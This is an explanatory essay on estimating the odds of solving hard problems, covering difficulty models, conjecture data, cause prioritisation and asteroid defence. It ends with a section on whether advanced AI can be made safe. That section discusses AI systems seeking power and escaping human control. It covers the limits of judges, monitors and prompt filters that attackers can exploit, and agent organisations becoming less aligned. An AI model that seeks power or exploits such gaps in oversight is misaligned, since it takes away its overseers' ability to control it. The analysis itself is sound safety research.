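Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the same value in a different way. Suppose something has a constant chance of ending in each period, but nobody knows the rate, and every rate from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. The longer it lasts, the more evidence observers have against the high rates, so the longer they expect it to continue, even though the thing itself has not changed. Similarly, an unsolved problem could look harder each year without becoming harder. Ord also shows that the pattern fades if people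 are certain the rate is above some positive minimum. Researchers who knew that each year's work had at least a 2% chance of success would eventually stop becoming more pessimistic.

A value of 1 is probably too optimistic for hard problems. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule in effect adds one imaginary success to the record, and that it works poorly when people have good reason to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* makes a similar criticism of Laplace's original rule, which gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance of happening in the first period.

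### Where the two versions break down

The box has sharp edges that nobody's real beliefs have. If a solution certainly exists and work is close to the ceiling, the formula makes success look imminent. In the example, the marginal chance falls to 1 in 368,000 when the researchers have put in 368,000 person-years, then rises to 1 in 95,000 at 900,000. The rise comes from the assumption that *D* cannot exceed a million. Allowing a 20% chance that there is no solution removes it, because each further failure is then also evidence that no solution exists.

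The Pareto version has no ceiling, but it implies that success could come at any minute, even though people can often see that it won't. Cotton-Barratt says nobody thinks that an extra $100 spent on fusion today will solve the problem today. He thinks this flaw has a limited effect, because a decision depends on what the extra money changes in the long run, and periods when success is visibly remote contribute little to that.

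Both versions can be wrong when people know something about the difficulty. Suppose a project includes 1,000 units of routine work as well as a puzzle of unknown difficulty. *D* must then be above 1,000 and may well be only a little above it, so the project can't be finished in the first 1,000 units but has a good chance of being finished in the next few. If people instead know a slow method that is certain to work for 100,000 units, and are looking for a faster one, they should give a substantial probability to *D* being exactly 100,000. In either case, they would do better to draw the probability curve they believe in than to use a formula.

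### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics has the longest record of people working on problems of unknown difficulty. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, AI Impacts, 2020) describes a sample of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians posed and resolved them. AI Impacts, a research group, collected the list in 2014 and updated it in 2020. Many of the conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would have made the typical wait look too short. The group therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics, to estimate the share of conjectures still open at a given age. The method takes each age up to that point at which somebody resolved a conjecture, finds the share of conjectures open until then that stayed open, and multiplies these shares. An unresolved conjecture is included up to its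 present age.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely. This means about 0.6% of the conjectures still open were resolved each year, whether they were ten years old or two hundred.

Hisano and Sornette (2012) had already made a similar study in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. They took 144 conjectures from Wikipedia's list, of which mathematicians had solved 60 by January 2012. The best-fitting exponential curve had a solution rate of 1% a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years. But three other families of curve, including the lognormal, did not fit significantly better or worse. One reason is that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, so most conjectures in the sample are young. Very long waits would therefore be rare in the data even if they were common in reality.

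Both samples consist of conjectures that people remember. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and that especially hard conjectures may become more famous. Hisano and Sornette suspect that many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve are missing.

The data also measure years, while the model is about effort. If each conjecture received the same attention every year, a constant rate would mean that a person-year had the same chance of success however much work had already failed, which would contradict both versions of the model. If the total effort spent on each conjecture grew by 2% a year, roughly in line with the growth of mathematics, a success rate of 1% a year would fit the Pareto version with α = 0.5. Doubling the total effort would then have a 29% chance of success. With the lower rate from AI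 Impacts, α would be about 0.3 and the chance 19%. These chances are not far from the 15% in the example, but nobody recorded how much attention the conjectures received, so the figures are at best weak support for the model.

One forecast in the 2012 paper shows how easy it is to forget to update on failure. Hisano and Sornette gave a 41% chance that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem, a central question in computer science, by 2024. A rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But the problem was still open in 2012, and the same rate gives only 11% over the remaining 12 years. Nobody had settled it by the end of 2024.

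### Tests that measure effort

Recent experiments with AI systems come closer to testing the model, because the experimenters know what each attempt cost. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. With up to $50 per conjecture, the best model in the full test resolved 147, or 30%. On a random subset of 100, with up to $200 each, the best score was 44%.

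The share of conjectures resolved rose roughly with the logarithm of spending, as the box predicts, gaining about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. For someone who knows nothing about a particular conjecture in the set, the chance that a given sum is enough to resolve it is the share that the models resolve for that sum. If the trend continued, raising the budget from $200 to $2,000 would resolve another 10 of the 56 conjectures left in the subset, so a conjecture still unresolved after $200 of work would have an 18% chance of being resolved.

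The test is limited evidence about hard problems. Adamczewski thinks most of these conjectures had received little attention, and that some of the Lean versions probably misstate the originals. The models also had information about their budgets, which may have changed how they worked.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ran a harder version in *FrontierMath Erdős*, using 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. With $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts with the pre-release model, many with larger budgets, brought the total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Another 56 remained unresolved after two to five attempts each. The extra spending led to more solutions, but five are too few to show the shape of the curve.

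### Luck and unequal resources

Cotton-Barratt concedes that *D* is not a fixed number, since one team may be luckier than another and people differ in how much they achieve in a year of work. He expects that allowing for this would not change the estimates much.

The Erdős experiments mostly support his view of luck. The model disproved one of the conjectures in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. That range is nearly sixfold, although the setup also varied between attempts. When people's estimates of difficulty already span four orders of magnitude, a sixfold range adds little to their uncertainty.

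Unequal resources are a more serious difficulty. Erdős posed another of the conjectures in 1931, and mathematicians worked on it for decades before the model disproved it for $405. Nobody would have predicted this from the total person-years of earlier work. Similar cases are becoming more common. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists AI-assisted papers that claim to have settled old problems, including a weaker form of a 1978 conjecture, but cautions that some of the claims may contain errors or repeat earlier work. Success rates from centuries of work without such tools may therefore be a poor guide to the future.

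The model can account for some of this if people measure effort by what it accomplishes. If a new tool makes each researcher ten times as productive, 1,000 researchers do the equivalent of 10,000 person-years of the old work in one year, which can double the total in the example. This works only when the tool speeds up the same kind of search. When it makes a new kind of search possible, the earlier failures are weak evidence about whether that search will succeed, and people should make a new estimate.

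### Partial success

Another objection is that success is rarely all or nothing. Medical researchers who fail to cure a cancer may still find a drug that adds two years to patients' lives, but that counts as a failure in a model with a single threshold for success.

Cotton-Barratt replies by treating a field as a collection of separate problems, each with its own threshold and benefit. If the difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude and the harder problems are not systematically more valuable, each doubling of total resources produces about the same benefit. This holds whether researchers choose the best problems first or the easiest, and it holds approximately even if they work on everything at once. One of his simulations had 100 problems with equal benefits, each 5% harder than the one before. When researchers worked on all of them at once, an extra unit of work at 1,000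 units was about a quarter as productive as one at 200, compared with about a fifth under logarithmic returns.

Some evidence from real fields supports this pattern. Cotton-Barratt reports that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while resources grow exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has behaved similarly, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that other causes may be involved. He also cites a study that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but faster growth in young ones, in line with the square root of resources.

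Cotton-Barratt recognises that the reply fails if one problem in the field matters far more than all the others, and he recommends going back to the single threshold in that case. The reply also depends on a problem's value not being strongly linked to its difficulty. A table in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) provides a small check on this. Mathematicians had graded 49 open problems in advance by how important a solution would be. AI systems, alone or with human help, had solved 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of the 18 in the next grade, 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". The more important problems were not clearly harder, but with only ten solved, a real link could easily fail to show up by chance.

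### Where the starting figures come from

The hardest objection to answer is that the starting figures are arbitrary. Not knowing a problem's difficulty is no reason to think that it lies between 100 and 1,000,000 person-years, or that a solution has an 80% chance of existing. Two ways of expressing ignorance, such as α = 0.22 and α = 1, can give answers that differ by a factor of more than three.

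People can reduce the arbitrariness by looking at similar problems. Adamczewski reports that the organisers of another collection of open mathematical problems estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. A report from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, uses several comparisons to estimate how long AGI might take. It starts with distributions based on the different comparisons, gives each a weight, and then lowers the weights of those that made success by 2020 likely. Choosing the comparisons still requires judgement, but other people can inspect and dispute the choice.

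It also helps to check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose reasonable people put the initial probability that a solution exists anywhere from 50% to 95%, and the ceiling anywhere from 100,000 to 100 million person-years. With the rest of the example unchanged, the chance that another 10,000 person-years of work will succeed is between 3% and 26%. At £100,000 per person-year, the work would cost £1 billion. The most pessimistic person should pay for it if it could prevent a loss of more than about £33 billion, and the most optimistic if the loss is more than about £4 billion. They can therefore all agree to go ahead if the loss would be £100 billion, but they need better estimates first if it would be £10 billion.

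## Comparing neglected problems with well-funded ones

Even if a problem is worth £1 billion of research, the same money might do more good elsewhere. Many funders compare problems by their importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how much closer extra resources would bring a solution) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem already has).

### Where the framework came from

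Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012) that he knew of no established philanthropist who listed every possible cause and chose among them by potential impact and underinvestment by others. His team looked at 82 foundations and found that climate change was moderately popular, but only two foundations worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other potential global catastrophe.

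GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. It developed the three criteria because it thought donors paid too little attention to which problem they should work on. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours then worked with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to make them quantitative. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the words "scale" and "solvability" for importance and tractability, and defines the factors as ratios:

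- importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra unit of resources

When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra unit of resources.

Suppose a disease does £1 billion of damage, funders spend £10 million on it, and experts expect that doubling the spending would solve 10% of the problem. A 1% increase in spending would then cost £100,000 and solve about 0.1% of the problem, preventing about £1 million of damage. Each extra pound would therefore prevent about £10 of damage.

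### An identity that needs estimates

The multiplication is an identity, like "distance equals speed multiplied by time". It holds for every problem, including hopeless ones, so we learn little from it, and any disagreement has to be about the estimates. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, notes that under idealised definitions the product equals expected value. He adds that the factors then stop being rules of thumb, and that people probably don't use those definitions in practice.

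Neglectedness is usually the easiest factor to estimate, because people can count money and staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding, so tuberculosis gets about a twelfth as much per death. This is a reason to look more closely at tuberculosis research, but the figures don't show what researchers would discover with another million dollars.

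Tractability is usually the hardest to estimate, because it requires a forecast. Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than it once did, and importance significantly more. It found that problems that looked intractable in the second year of work could look tractable by the fifth. One of its examples is the American movement to build more housing, which it supported early and which has since won major changes to the law in New York and California.

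How broadly a problem is defined also affects the result. 80,000 Hours points out that "combating malaria" will look better than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. An advocate could exploit this by defining a favourite problem narrowly and its rival broadly.

Multiplying the average of each factor can also give a badly wrong answer when the factors are connected. Suppose a town's water is contaminated, and the cause is equally likely to be a cracked pipe or a poisoned aquifer. Fixing the pipe would be easy and worth £1 million. Cleaning the aquifer would be worth £1 billion, but nobody can do it. An attempt to solve the problem is therefore worth £500,000, a 50% chance of gaining £1 million. Multiplying the average benefit of a solution, about £500 million, by the average chance of success, 50%, gives about £250 million because it ignores the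 fact that the attempt succeeds only when the benefit is small.

### A worked comparison

The box model of difficulty gives estimates for a case with two equally important problems. Each could plausibly need up to 1,000,000 person-years of work. Researchers have put 100 person-years into one and 10,000 into the other without solving either. The case also assumes that people could complete the full million in time, so they could find any solution that exists.

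| | Neglected problem | Well-funded problem |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years so far | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance that doubling the effort succeeds, if the problem is solvable | 7.5% | 15% |
| Chance from one more person-year, if the problem is solvable | 1 in 921 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Current belief that the problem is solvable | 10% | 90% |
| Overall chance from one more person-year | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 51,000 |

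If both problems are solvable, Cotton-Barratt's formula for the marginal chance of success implies that one more person-year is 50 times as likely to solve the neglected one. A person-year is a hundred times larger as a share of the work already done on the neglected problem, but each doubling of that work is only half as likely to succeed as a doubling on the well-funded one, because there are twice as many doublings left to cover.

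The neglected problem can therefore keep its advantage even if it is much less likely to be solvable. If its chance of being solvable is 10% and the well-funded problem's is 90%, the advantage falls from 50:1 to about 5.6:1. The two problems break even when the neglected one's chance is a fiftieth of the other's, which here is 1.8%. The 10% and 90% estimates already take the failed work into account.

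Importance can also reverse the ranking. If solving the well-funded problem would do ten times as much good, that outweighs the neglected problem's 5.6-fold lead, and an extra person-year should go to the well-funded one. Even with the full calculation, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident about a ranking only when one problem comes out at least 100 times better, and it regards a lead of about thirtyfold or less as a close call.

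The neglected problem's lead also shrinks as people work on it. After roughly 470 more person-years of unsuccessful work, the two problems would offer the same chance of success per person-year. One researcher choosing a career can ignore this, but it matters to a government with 5,000 person-years to allocate. If the government had to put them all into one problem, it would have about a 4.3% chance of solving the neglected one and a 7.9% chance of solving the well-funded one. It would do better to start with the neglected problem and then divide the remaining person-years between the two. Coefficient Giving's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) describes a similar principle, equalising marginal returns, as one of the two frameworks behind its global health and wellbeing grants.

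### How much tractability can vary

Thomas Kwa argued in a 2022 post, listed on the EA Forum's *Tractability* page, that problems rarely differ a thousandfold in tractability. Under certain assumptions, he thinks most fall within a hundredfold range. If he is right, a critic who accepts that a problem is large and neglected would rarely be correct to call it a thousand times less tractable than the alternatives.

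The argument starts from a typical problem, for which doubling the resources gives a 10% chance of a solution. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable, and people rarely neglect such an opportunity if the problem matters much. A problem a tenth as tractable would have about a 1% chance per doubling, so a roughly 10% chance would require ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources. Kwa thinks humanity could do much better than that with a thousand times the resources, even on very hard problems such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or starting a colony on Mars.

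The box model supports the lower end of this range. If a solution certainly exists, a 1% chance per doubling means that 100 doublings remain before the ceiling. That would put the ceiling at about 10³⁰ times the work already done, which is more than any civilisation could do. A very low estimate of tractability must therefore be based mainly on doubt that a solution exists, or on evidence that the next doubling is unusually unpromising.

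Kwa assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last. Clearing a rubbish heap is different, because each lorry-load removes the same amount however many have already gone. He also assumes that the problem can be solved in theory and that somebody has a plan of attack. As far as anyone knows, teleportation meets neither condition, so doubling the number of researchers might achieve nothing. The neglected problem in the table is already slightly outside the range. If we put the chance that it is solvable at 10%, doubling the effort has only a 0.75% chance of success.

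Kwa's range therefore applies best to problems that people have already judged feasible. A critic who claims that one such problem is a thousand times less tractable than another should explain why.

### Why one number for difficulty misleads

People who argue for a project often assume a single figure for how hard the problem is. Suppose researchers have spent 10,000 person-years on the well-funded problem and somebody estimates that solving it will take 11,000 in total. Adding another 2,000 then seems certain to solve it, but would seem pointless if the estimate were 50,000.

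Under the box model, those 2,000 person-years have about a 4% chance of solving the problem if it is solvable. The first estimate makes the campaign look about 25 times as effective as it is, and the second leaves out a chance that might justify the work. Like the hillside drains, the campaign can be worth funding even though it will probably make no difference. But its supporters should not claim credit for the whole value of a solution just because their best guess puts success slightly beyond the current budget.

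### When neglect is a warning

A problem may have few people working on it because well-informed people looked at it and gave up. 80,000 Hours offers ageing as a possible example. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, but few institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* expresses the objection as a simple model. The good done by a cause is its promise multiplied by the logarithm of its funding, so an extra pound does good in proportion to promise divided by funding. If other funders choose at random, a cause with a hundredth of the funding offers a hundred times as much good per pound. But if they share the donor's values and know how promising each cause is, they will move money to the best opportunities until every funded cause offers the same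 return and unfunded causes offer less. Real funders fall between these two cases, so neglect is usually weaker evidence of an opportunity than diminishing returns alone would suggest.

The objection is stronger against some estimates than others. Someone who gave the neglected problem a 10% chance of being solvable, partly because so few experts worked on it, has already allowed for the experts' judgement. Someone who has not could estimate how often experts neglect solvable and unsolvable problems. Suppose this person starts at 50% and thinks experts would neglect 90% of unsolvable problems like this one and 30% of solvable ones. Learning that experts have neglected it should lower the estimate to 25%. The neglected problem would still lead by about 14 to 1.

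Neglect would lower the belief that a problem is solvable from 50% to the break-even point of 1.8% only if it were about 55 times as common among unsolvable problems as among solvable ones. Experts would then have to overlook fewer than 2% of solvable problems. That is hard to believe about risks that no market rewards anyone for reducing, though it might be true in a crowded branch of physics with prizes for every result.

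The best reply to the objection is therefore to find out why people neglect the problem. The same article recommends looking for causes that other funders value less than the donor does, because this kind of neglect is unrelated to whether the work would succeed. 80,000 Hours similarly thinks society greatly undervalues the interests of future generations. It also suggests asking whether one would expect markets, governments or other donors to solve the problem, and whether the research falls between two academic disciplines.

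Lead poisoning seems to have been neglected despite being tractable. Coefficient Giving reports that it kills more than 1.5 million people a year but attracted only about $10–15 million in annual philanthropy before 2024. Yet after a 2019 study found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and the authorities acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%, according to a follow-up study. Coefficient Giving's new fund spent $42 million in its first year, more than tripling the previous rate of philanthropic spending. A funder could use a successful intervention to check whether lead was neglected because it was intractable, but when a problem has no such record, the funder has to ask people who left the field why they left.

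### When small efforts achieve nothing

The first money spent on a problem does the most good only if returns diminish from the start. Many efforts achieve little until they reach a minimum size. Half a bridge carries no traffic, and a political campaign that wins 49% of the vote may change no laws. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million could not have vaccinated billions of people.

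*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* gives an economic reason why increasing returns may be common in charity. A firm whose costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and keep growing until its costs stop falling. A charity in the same position has to persuade donors that more money would make it more effective, and they may not notice or care, so it can remain below its most efficient size for years. 80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas, and that increasing returns are more likely within particular organisations.

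Uncertainty about the threshold answers part of the objection. The box model has a threshold too, but nobody knows where it is, so each extra unit of work has some chance of crossing it. This answer fails when people know that the threshold is far away. If the neglected problem needed at least 5,000 person-years of routine work, and only 1,000 would ever be available, the next person-year would have no chance of leading to a solution.

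A funder in that position should compare whole programmes instead of single person-years, including the cost of training people in a field that has no teachers yet. A small grant can still be worthwhile if it persuades others to pay for the rest, but making one for that reason is a bet on what they will do. Coefficient Giving says its multi-year commitments can help establish a neglected field and bring in other funders.

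### When other people are about to act

Today's spending can also be a poor guide to how neglected a problem will be when the harm occurs. Cotton-Barratt recommends comparing what would happen with and without the extra investment. If others are about to spend heavily on a problem, an extra person-year may only bring forward work they would have done anyway.

In the worked comparison, suppose other people will bring the total on the neglected problem to 1,100 person-years before the deadline. One more person-year will then decide the outcome only if the problem's difficulty lies between 1,100 and 1,101 person-years. The chance of this is about 1 in 101,000, compared with 1 in 51,000 for the well-funded problem if nobody else adds work to it. The well-funded problem is now the better choice by 2 to 1. If others also double its total, to 20,000, the two problems are about equal.

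With these estimates, the neglected problem stays ahead as long as the total work it receives by the deadline is less than an eighteenth of the other's. A funder should therefore ask both how much work each problem has received so far and how much it will have received by the deadline.

Early work on a problem can still be valuable after others start working on it. A disease that kills people every year is worth curing a year sooner, even if somebody would have found the cure eventually. The first researchers may also work out which questions later ones should study. But finding a solution sooner adds nothing if the only benefit is having it by a fixed date and others would have found it by then.

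### Asteroid impacts

The search for dangerous asteroids began with very little money and now has much more. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs, yet a decade later only a handful of astronomers were looking for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Large impacts are so rare that no voter remembers one and no company profits from preventing one. This helps explain why the search was neglected, so the neglect was only weak evidence that it was hopeless.

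In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. It spent about $4 million a year on the search for most of the next decade. In 2011 it announced that astronomers had found 93% of an estimated 981, and that none of those found was on course to hit the Earth in the following century. The effort had cost NASA about $50 million. That figure slightly understates the resources involved, because one of the most productive surveys used telescopes that the US Air Force had developed to track satellites.

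Further progress has cost more. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. There are probably about 25,000 of them, and astronomers had found fewer than half by 2025. Most could devastate a region but would not threaten humanity's survival. By 2019 NASA was spending about $150 million a year on planetary defence. It is now building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will cost more than $1 billion and could launch as early as September 2027. The early searches removed most of the uncertainty about the worst impacts for a small fraction of the telescope's cost.

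Deflecting an asteroid has a threshold that searching for asteroids lacks, because a spacecraft that doesn't reach its target has no effect. NASA spent about $325 million on DART, which it crashed into the asteroid Dimorphos on 26 September 2022. Dimorphos is about 150 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, once every 11 hours 55 minutes before the impact. To succeed, the mission had to change that period by at least 73 seconds, and astronomers measured a change of about 33 minutes. Debris thrown off the surface added to the push, so Dimorphos gained about 3.6 times as much momentum as the spacecraft alone would have given it. That figure could be anywhere from about 2.2 to 4.9, because nobody has measured the asteroid's mass. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft, which launched in October 2024, is due to reach Dimorphos in late 2026 and measure its mass.

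In early 2025, astronomers used the search network to track 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. In February they put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%, but within days new observations had reduced that almost to zero. In June, the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile reported more than 2,000 previously unknown asteroids, including seven near-Earth asteroids, from about ten hours of observing. By the end of the year, astronomers had catalogued over 40,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes.

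This record does not make asteroid work the best use of additional money. In 80,000 Hours' table of illustrative examples, identifying every risky asteroid is worth about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics is worth a million times more. The organisation warns that such comparisons are extremely uncertain, but the gap is large enough to outweigh asteroid work being considerably cheaper.

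DART also tested only one small target. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide, about the size of the one Alvarez's team proposed, has roughly 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. The same spacecraft would barely move it, so deflecting it would require decades of warning, a far stronger push, or both.

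## A worked case: whether advanced AI can be made safe

AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI can be made safe at all. This differs from asteroid risk, where astronomers know in principle how to deflect an asteroid and argue mainly about its size and how much warning they would get. Some AI researchers think the methods companies already use will be enough, while others think they have proved that no method can be. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "safe".

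### What would count as success

The hard version of the problem concerns superintelligence. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, starts from two goals. The first, Safety, is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. The second, Benefits, is to gain access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. People fail on the alignment problem if they fail on Safety, and there are three ways to avoid failing.

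People avoid the problem if nobody builds superintelligent agents, as is the case today. They handle it if they build such agents and stay in control, but can safely use only a few of the agents' abilities, perhaps for mathematics research in a tightly restricted environment. They solve it if they stay in control and can also safely get the main benefits from the agents.

Avoiding the problem need not mean giving up the benefits. Carlsmith suggests people might get most of them from AI that does not pursue goals of its own, or from enhanced human thinking. He calls staying safe without those benefits "costly non-failure", and he would accept it if necessary. His earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, point out that avoidance works only as long as nobody builds AI that pursues its own goals.

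Making AI "safe enough" is a different target from solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense. A laboratory could solve the problem and still see a catastrophe a month later, because a less careful rival had already lost control of its own system. He therefore distinguishes two standards for the extra burden that safety places on developers. Under "fully competitive safety", the burden is so small that a careful developer can keep up with even the most reckless one. Under "adequately competitive safety", it is small enough, given the rivals that actually exist, that no loss of control occurs. The adequate standard is closest to what people usually mean by "safe enough", and a world could meet it without solving the problem, by never building superintelligence.

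Some writers want methods that work for the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, or safety that lasts forever, or an AI that shares human values completely. Carlsmith requires none of these. He thinks people who had one trustworthy superintelligence could ask it to help make the next one safe, and to tell them honestly if it couldn't.

### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

In 2021 Roman Yampolskiy still described the solvability of the control problem as an open question. A year later, Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the answer is no. He considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and he distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

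- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good.

He argues against explicit control with a paradox. If someone orders the AI to disobey, it disobeys whether or not it follows the order, so it is not under explicit control. He also argues that under delegated control, an AI acting on the wishes of a wiser future humanity would be serving people very unlike us, leaving us neither in charge nor safe. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

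The paradox proves that no machine can obey every possible order. But no human employee can either, and a shop assistant who responds to the order "Disobey!" by asking what the manager means is not dangerous. The argument about the two compromises is not a proof in the same sense, because it relies on the claim that safety and control trade off against each other. Yampolskiy also accepts that a system somewhere between the extremes could be very useful and pose only "a limited degree of risk".

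He shows, then, that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control with 100% certainty. To conclude that the problem is unsolvable, he adds the premise that partial safety is worthless when extinction is possible. Expected value does not support that premise. A method that cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 2% would be one of the most valuable inventions in history, even though the remaining risk would be terrible.

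*The Impossibility of AI Containment*, by the Cambridge researcher Sawsan Haider, has a similar gap. It argues that complete control is unattainable, but defines it as full predictability plus total adherence to safety requirements, a level of control nobody has over a hospital or an airline.

Yampolskiy leaves easier cases for later work, and he grants that people can verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program line by line. He expects that everyone will eventually face the hardest case as AI advances. If he is right, people who build only modest systems are delaying that case, and the delay may be quite valuable.

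### Proofs modelled on the halting problem

A second group of arguments uses a theorem about computer programs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this to AI. They assume that somebody has already written a "judge", a function that looks at an input and an output and correctly says whether the output is acceptable. The question is whether a checker could tell, for any AI program, whether the judge would approve of everything it does. In outline, the proof runs:

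1. Suppose such a checker exists.
2. Write a new AI program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the new program's own code.
3. If the checker answers "aligned", the program produces something the judge rejects. If it answers "misaligned", the program behaves well.
4. The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker is right about every program.

The proof applies to checkers that must work on all possible programs, including programs written to fool them, and not to systems that engineers choose because they can check them. Melo and colleagues themselves point out that engineers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems if they start with components proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. Structural engineers similarly have no method for deciding whether an arbitrary heap of steel will stand up, so they build kinds of bridges whose strength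 they can calculate.

In one very simple proposed design, a judge inspects each output the AI produces. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a harmless standard reply instead, so it never releases anything the judge rejects. The difficulty is all in writing the judge, which would have to recognise every harmful piece of advice, computer code or chemistry.

The design also requires the AI to finish its work so that there is a result to inspect. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, but an agent that keeps calling the network in a loop may not, and a judge that approves each step separately may miss their combined effect. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps, which restores the guarantee that the system will stop but makes it somewhat less capable.

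Somebody could in principle check a network that takes inputs of fixed size by trying every input, but in practice there are too many to try. An input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws the same conclusion from Rice's theorem, and notes that the theorem concerns only a program's behaviour. Anyone can check whether a program's description has at most 100 states by looking at it. The paper then adds an argument from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so an AI might be safe even though nobody could prove it from those axioms. The argument does not show that this is the case for the particular system a company wants to release.

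*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, notes that each such theorem shows only that a problem cannot be solved "as described in the claim". The theorem here rules out a universal checker, which nobody needs in order to build a single safe system. It does count against the common practice of training a huge network and only afterwards asking whether it is safe. Nobody has proved that today's networks are uncheckable, but companies did not design them to be easy to check, and a company that switched to a more checkable design might lose customers to a rival that did not.

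### Results on how long checking would take

Newer work examines how much computing a check would need when one is possible. Gerrit Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects the main results. Agarwal (2026) shows that deciding whether a simple feed-forward network has a given alignment property on all its inputs is "NP-hard". Most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists for every case of an NP-hard problem, because it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found none. Yao (2025) describes settings in which checking a strict safety requirement is "coNP-complete". For such problems, one bad example proves a system unsafe, but there may be no short proof that it has none.

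These worst-case results show that some networks in the class are very hard to check, but Großmann states that the results do not imply that every restricted system is hard. School timetabling is also NP-hard in its general form, yet schools produce timetables every year. The theorems do not establish whether the networks companies train are more like ordinary timetables or more like the worst case.

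Großmann reports another result, in which Ball and colleagues (2026) construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by reading the prompts. These models are also special constructions, but the result matters more in practice than the others because attackers deliberately look for the worst case. A developer who used only a prompt filter would be relying on attackers not to find such a case.

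Agarwal also shows that no finite number of observations can certify good behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs. This is true of any tested product. An aircraft that has landed safely 10,000 times may crash on the next flight. Regulators accept aircraft anyway because they understand the parts and can tolerate a small failure rate. Nobody understands the parts of an AI system nearly as well, and Großmann adds that rare failures accumulate at scale. If AI systems took a billion actions a day and one in a million went wrong, there would be 1,000 failures every day. A society could tolerate 1,000 wrongly booked hotels a day, but not 1,000 failures of which one could be irreversible.

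Großmann concludes that AI safety is a continuing task that no single proof about a model will ever finish. His conclusion rules out permanent safety, which Carlsmith does not ask for. Großmann also argues that well-aligned systems can do harm together, and cites work by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which organisations made of several AI agents reached their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned.

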